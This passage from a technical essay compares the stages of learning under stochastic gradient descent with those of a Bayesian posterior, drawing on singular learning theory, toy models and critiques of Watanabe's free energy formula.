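The fifth skill takes about 13 times as long to learn as the first, and about 13 times as many samples to find. Increasing either training time or sample size therefore adds skills in the same order and with the same spacing. Nam and colleagues show that the test loss also falls at the same rate, as *T*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)) when training time *T* is the limit and as *D*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)) when the number of samples *D* is the limit. When *α* is 0.6, a tenfold increase in whichever is the limit cuts the loss by about 58%.

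However, the number of steps that corresponds to one sample depends on how the model is trained. Halving the learning rate doubles all the times in the fresh-data column but leaves the samples column unchanged. Starting each skill at 0.01 instead of 0.001 cuts the times by about a third.

The fixed dataset also produces different stages. By chance, it has one example each of skills 3 and 4, so the model learns them together, whereas a model trained on fresh data would learn them about 200 steps apart. It never learns skill 5, which leaves its final test loss at only about 4.5% of the starting loss. Two models can therefore have similar losses even if one has missed a whole stage, provided that stage concerns something rare.

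Real networks don't have the skills built in, so they must also work out which bits matter. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues added one adjustable constant, which they set by training a two-layer network on a single skill. The model then predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each one as training time, dataset size or the number of hidden units increased. It also predicted when a transformer would learn each skill. The adjustment doesn't account for Liu and colleagues' finding that networks learn parity faster from a small fixed dataset.

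These results support a link between training time and data better than a comparison of total errors would, because they follow each skill separately. But neither measure of progress involves a posterior, since the model trained on *D* samples also learns by gradient descent.

### One pass over the data and a fit to the data

The comparison with a posterior is hardest to justify, even when every sample is fresh. A posterior on *m* samples takes all of them into account together, whereas one-pass training uses each sample only once, to make a small change to the network's current weights.

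Estimating an average shows the difference. Suppose a program starts with a guess and moves it part of the way towards each new measurement. If it moves 1/*t* of the way at the *t*-th measurement, the guess always equals the average of the measurements so far, which is also the centre of the posterior if the prior is flat. With other step sizes, the guess is less accurate. The table shows how many measurements an exact average would need to be as accurate as each guess.

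| Share of the distance moved at measurement *t* | Equivalent number of measurements after 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1/*t* | 1,000 |
| 2/*t* | about 750 |
| 5/*t* | about 360 |
| Always 0.1 | about 19 |

In the last row, the equivalent number would still be 19 after a million measurements, because each new measurement partly overwrites the earlier ones.

*A Bayesian Approach for Online Classifier Ensemble* (2015) gives a similar result for combining classifiers. The posterior mean converges to the best combination faster than SGD does, unless SGD uses the optimal step size. The analysis covers convergence to one best answer, which is much simpler than moving between regions of weight settings. Even so, it shows that one pass over *m* samples can extract less from them than a posterior does. Further passes helped in many of the earlier experiments, which also suggests that one pass leaves useful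 information unused.

A loss of efficiency alone would not change the order of the stages. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes toy models in which the order can also change. Its experiments compare many SGD runs with the posterior on the same number of samples. The random starting weights serve as the prior.

Each model has one or two weights and multiplies the input by *p*(*w*), a polynomial in those weights. The labels contain random noise. In one example with two weights, the best solutions form a line, and the loss is flattest at one point on it. As the number of samples grows, the posterior first spreads along the line and then concentrates at that point.

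SGD does the same if the loss rises quadratically on either side of the line. The runs reach the line, zigzag across it and gradually move to the flattest point. At any finite time, their distribution along the line differs from the posterior's, but the two stages come in the same order.

In another version, the loss rises more slowly than quadratically on either side of the line. The posterior still concentrates at the flattest point, but the SGD runs stop close to the line and stay spread out along it, even though no barrier of high loss blocks them.

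The gradient explains the difference. At one of the best solutions, the only remaining error on a sample is its noise *ε*, so the gradient of the squared error is

−2*εx* *p*′(*w*)

where *x* is the input and *p*′ is the slope of the polynomial. If the slope isn't zero, the noise in each batch pushes the weights off the line, and the loss beside the line can then guide them towards the flattest point. If the slope is zero, the noise has no effect and the weights don't move. Flat directions attract the posterior because they contain many good settings, but the same flatness can hold SGD in place.

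The experiments also included models with one weight and two solutions separated by a barrier. When the loss around the starting solution was steep enough and the learning rate high enough, every run eventually crossed to the flatter solution, which the posterior also favours. When both solutions were very flat, no run crossed, even with momentum.

Models with two weights are very different from a neural network, where SGD usually has many non-flat directions along which it could escape. But they still rule out a general principle that one-pass training goes through the stages of the posterior. Any such correspondence must come from the particular network and task.

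### Where long training ends up

The best theoretical link between SGD and Bayesian learning concerns the distribution of the weights after very long training at a constant learning rate. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose SGD's settings so that this distribution is close to the posterior, with examples from linear and logistic regression.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the assumptions behind a version of this result. The batches must be much smaller than the dataset, the learning rate must be small, and the amount of noise must change only slowly as the weights move.

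A model with one weight shows what determines the equivalent sample size. Suppose the loss per sample is ½*hw*² near its minimum and the model describes the data correctly. The variance of the gradient noise for a batch of size *B* is then about *h*/*B*. With a learning rate of *η*, the weight settles into a distribution with a variance of about *η*/(2*B*). A posterior on *N* samples has a variance of 1/(*Nh*). The two are equal when

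*N* = 2*B*/(*ηh*)

The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. With batches of 128, *h* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the spread of SGD settles to that of a posterior on 2,560 samples and stays there however long training runs. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises the equivalent sample size to 25,600. If this carried over to real networks, lowering the learning rate would do more than adding steps to make late training resemble a posterior on more data.

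Neural networks don't have the simple quadratic minima that this calculation assumes. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) extends the long-run result to networks with many flat directions. It describes SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material, where a particle moves freely in some places and slowly in others. The learning coefficient measures how much room there is around a solution, and the spectral dimension measures how quickly SGD spreads through that room.

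Together these predict how far the weights travel. In an ordinary random walk, doubling the distance takes four times as many steps. In a small language model that Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained further on children's stories, it took about eight times as many. In three image classifiers, the weights hardly moved. The model of slow diffusion fitted these measurements closely.

They then derived the distribution that SGD settles into around a solution, if it settles at all. It is a tempered version of the posterior, with each probability raised to some power. A power of one half, for example, turns odds of 100 to 1 into odds of 10 to 1. Here the power depends on how easily SGD can move around near the solution.

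To test this, they trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared them with an approximate sample from the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but after correcting for the tempering, the two distributions almost agreed. Part of the agreement comes from fitting, because the researchers chose one constant in the correction based on how well it made the predicted and observed distributions match.

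The result doesn't settle whether the earlier stages come in the same order. Under Hennick and De Baerdemacker's assumptions, runs with very different early histories would end up with the same final distribution. They also derive the result for a region where the learning coefficient is roughly constant, which they note tends to be true away from phase transitions. The developmental hypothesis is about what happens at those transitions.

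A settled distribution may never arise in practice. Most training runs stop long before they could reach one, and label noise could keep the weights moving between solutions indefinitely. The conference version of *Almost Bayesian* (2026) also limits the claim to plain SGD.

*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) connects early stopping with simplicity. Many different functions reach about the same loss in a limited number of steps, so the network has fewer effective parameters than it would after longer training. This suggests that simple solutions may also come first because complex ones take longer to reach, regardless of which have higher posterior probability.

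### Whether the formulas apply to real networks

The Bayesian side also has a problem, because Watanabe's free energy formula is exact only in the limit where the number of samples grows and the network stays the same. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that real networks may be far from this limit, since they have so many weights that the terms the formula leaves out can be very large. In the worst case, the number of samples needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

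The essay also objects that the formula depends on directions being exactly flat, or flat in an exact mathematical form, while real networks and data only approximate this. For example, a loss of *w*⁴ has a learning coefficient of ¼. Adding a tiny quadratic term, to give *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*², strictly raises the coefficient to ½. But the quadratic term is larger only when *w*² is below 0.0001, and the posterior doesn't narrow to that range until there are about 100 million samples. With fewer samples, the posterior behaves as if the coefficient were still ¼.

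In this example, the approximate model is more useful at realistic sample sizes. The difficulty comes when many directions differ in how flat they are. The essay's example is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two others. The strengths of the matrix's components, called singular values, often fall gradually, with the *i*-th roughly proportional to *i*^(−0.4). The 101st is then only 0.4% smaller than the 100th, so there is no natural point after which to treat the rest as zero. According to the essay, predictions that set a cutoff anyway give the wrong growth in free energy as the dataset gets larger.

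In another of its examples, a network learns modular addition, and the free energy depends mainly on many neurons that each follow the same probability distribution. The area around any single solution contributes little.

In the interview with Filan, Murfet replied that experiments have to decide whether the limit is a good guide. He agreed that the unknown smaller terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions, even in toy models. But his group looked for the transitions in the polygon autoencoder and found them at a few hundred samples. He also said it remains unclear whether the prediction is relevant to very large models.

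The polygon result answers the objection for a network with 18 parameters, though the predicted sample size was uncertain by about a factor of two. It doesn't show that the formula works for a network with millions of weights. The essay accepts that worst-case requirements are often much stricter than practice requires, and it treats the estimated learning coefficient as a useful measurement even where the formula fails. A posterior could still have stages in that case, but the formula could no longer be used to predict the sample sizes at which they occur, so comparisons with training would have to sample the posterior directly.

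### Where the correspondence stops

Some stages of learning need more information than a fixed dataset contains, as when the dataset has no examples of the parity skill. A fixed-data run may therefore keep up with a fresh-data run for many epochs and still never reach the later stages that the fresh-data run reaches. The same limit applies to a posterior conditioned on the fixed dataset.

A fixed-data run can also go through stages that a fresh-data run doesn't. In Montanari and Urbani's two-layer networks, repeated exposure to the same noise makes the network lose a feature it has learned. But Carroll and colleagues' experiment on linear regression shows that not all memorisation comes from repeated samples.

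Carroll and colleagues used in-context linear regression, as Hoogland and colleagues had. For each model, they drew a fixed set of linear relationships and built every sequence from it. The sets ranged in size from one relationship to 32,768, and one further model had an unlimited supply. A transformer can use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new relationships, or it can learn the particular relationships in the set and work out which one applies. The second method is more accurate on sequences built from that set.

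With sets of intermediate size, the transformers first moved towards the general method and then specialised. Their error on new relationships fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the same trade-off that governs the posterior, with the general method coming first because it is simpler, though less accurate. Their estimates of the learning coefficient support this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where training steps affected the transformers much as sample size affects the posterior.

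Training on new sequences wouldn't prevent this kind of memorisation, because the limited set of relationships is part of the distribution and specialising in them lowers the population loss. We should therefore expect the same memorisation in fresh-data runs and in the posterior. By contrast, memorising the noise in individual labels helps only if those labels come up again.

Even when both runs go through the same stages, reusing data can change the timing. When Arnaboldi and colleagues trained networks on a target with two directions, reuse nearly removed the long plateau before the networks learned the second direction. In that case, a step on reused data can't be equivalent to the same number of fresh samples throughout training.

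Deep linear networks are among the best cases for the developmental hypothesis, and they show that a match in order is much weaker than a match in numbers. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, so it can only learn a single overall matrix. Starting from small weights, it typically learns the strongest component of the target matrix first, then the next strongest, and so on. Murfet told Filan that the posterior of these networks moves through the same series of increasingly complex solutions.

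The numbers behave differently. With two layers and uncorrelated inputs, a component of strength *s* grows in the same way as a skill in the parity model, so the time needed to learn it is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. For the posterior, learning the component lowers the loss by *s*²/2 per sample if the noise has a variance of 1. The free energy formula then puts the critical sample size at

*n* *s*²/2 = Δ*λ* log *n*

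where Δ*λ* is the increase in the learning coefficient. The table uses a value of 5 for Δ*λ* and leaves out the constants in the formula.

| Strength of the component | Relative training time | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 215 |
| 0.25 | 4 | about 1,120 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the training time grows by a factor of 4 while the critical sample size grows by a factor of about 31. In a fresh-data run with a constant batch size, the number of samples used is proportional to the number of steps, so it also grows by a factor of only 4. If the number of samples used matched the posterior's critical sample size at the first transition, it would fall far below the critical sample size at the later ones.
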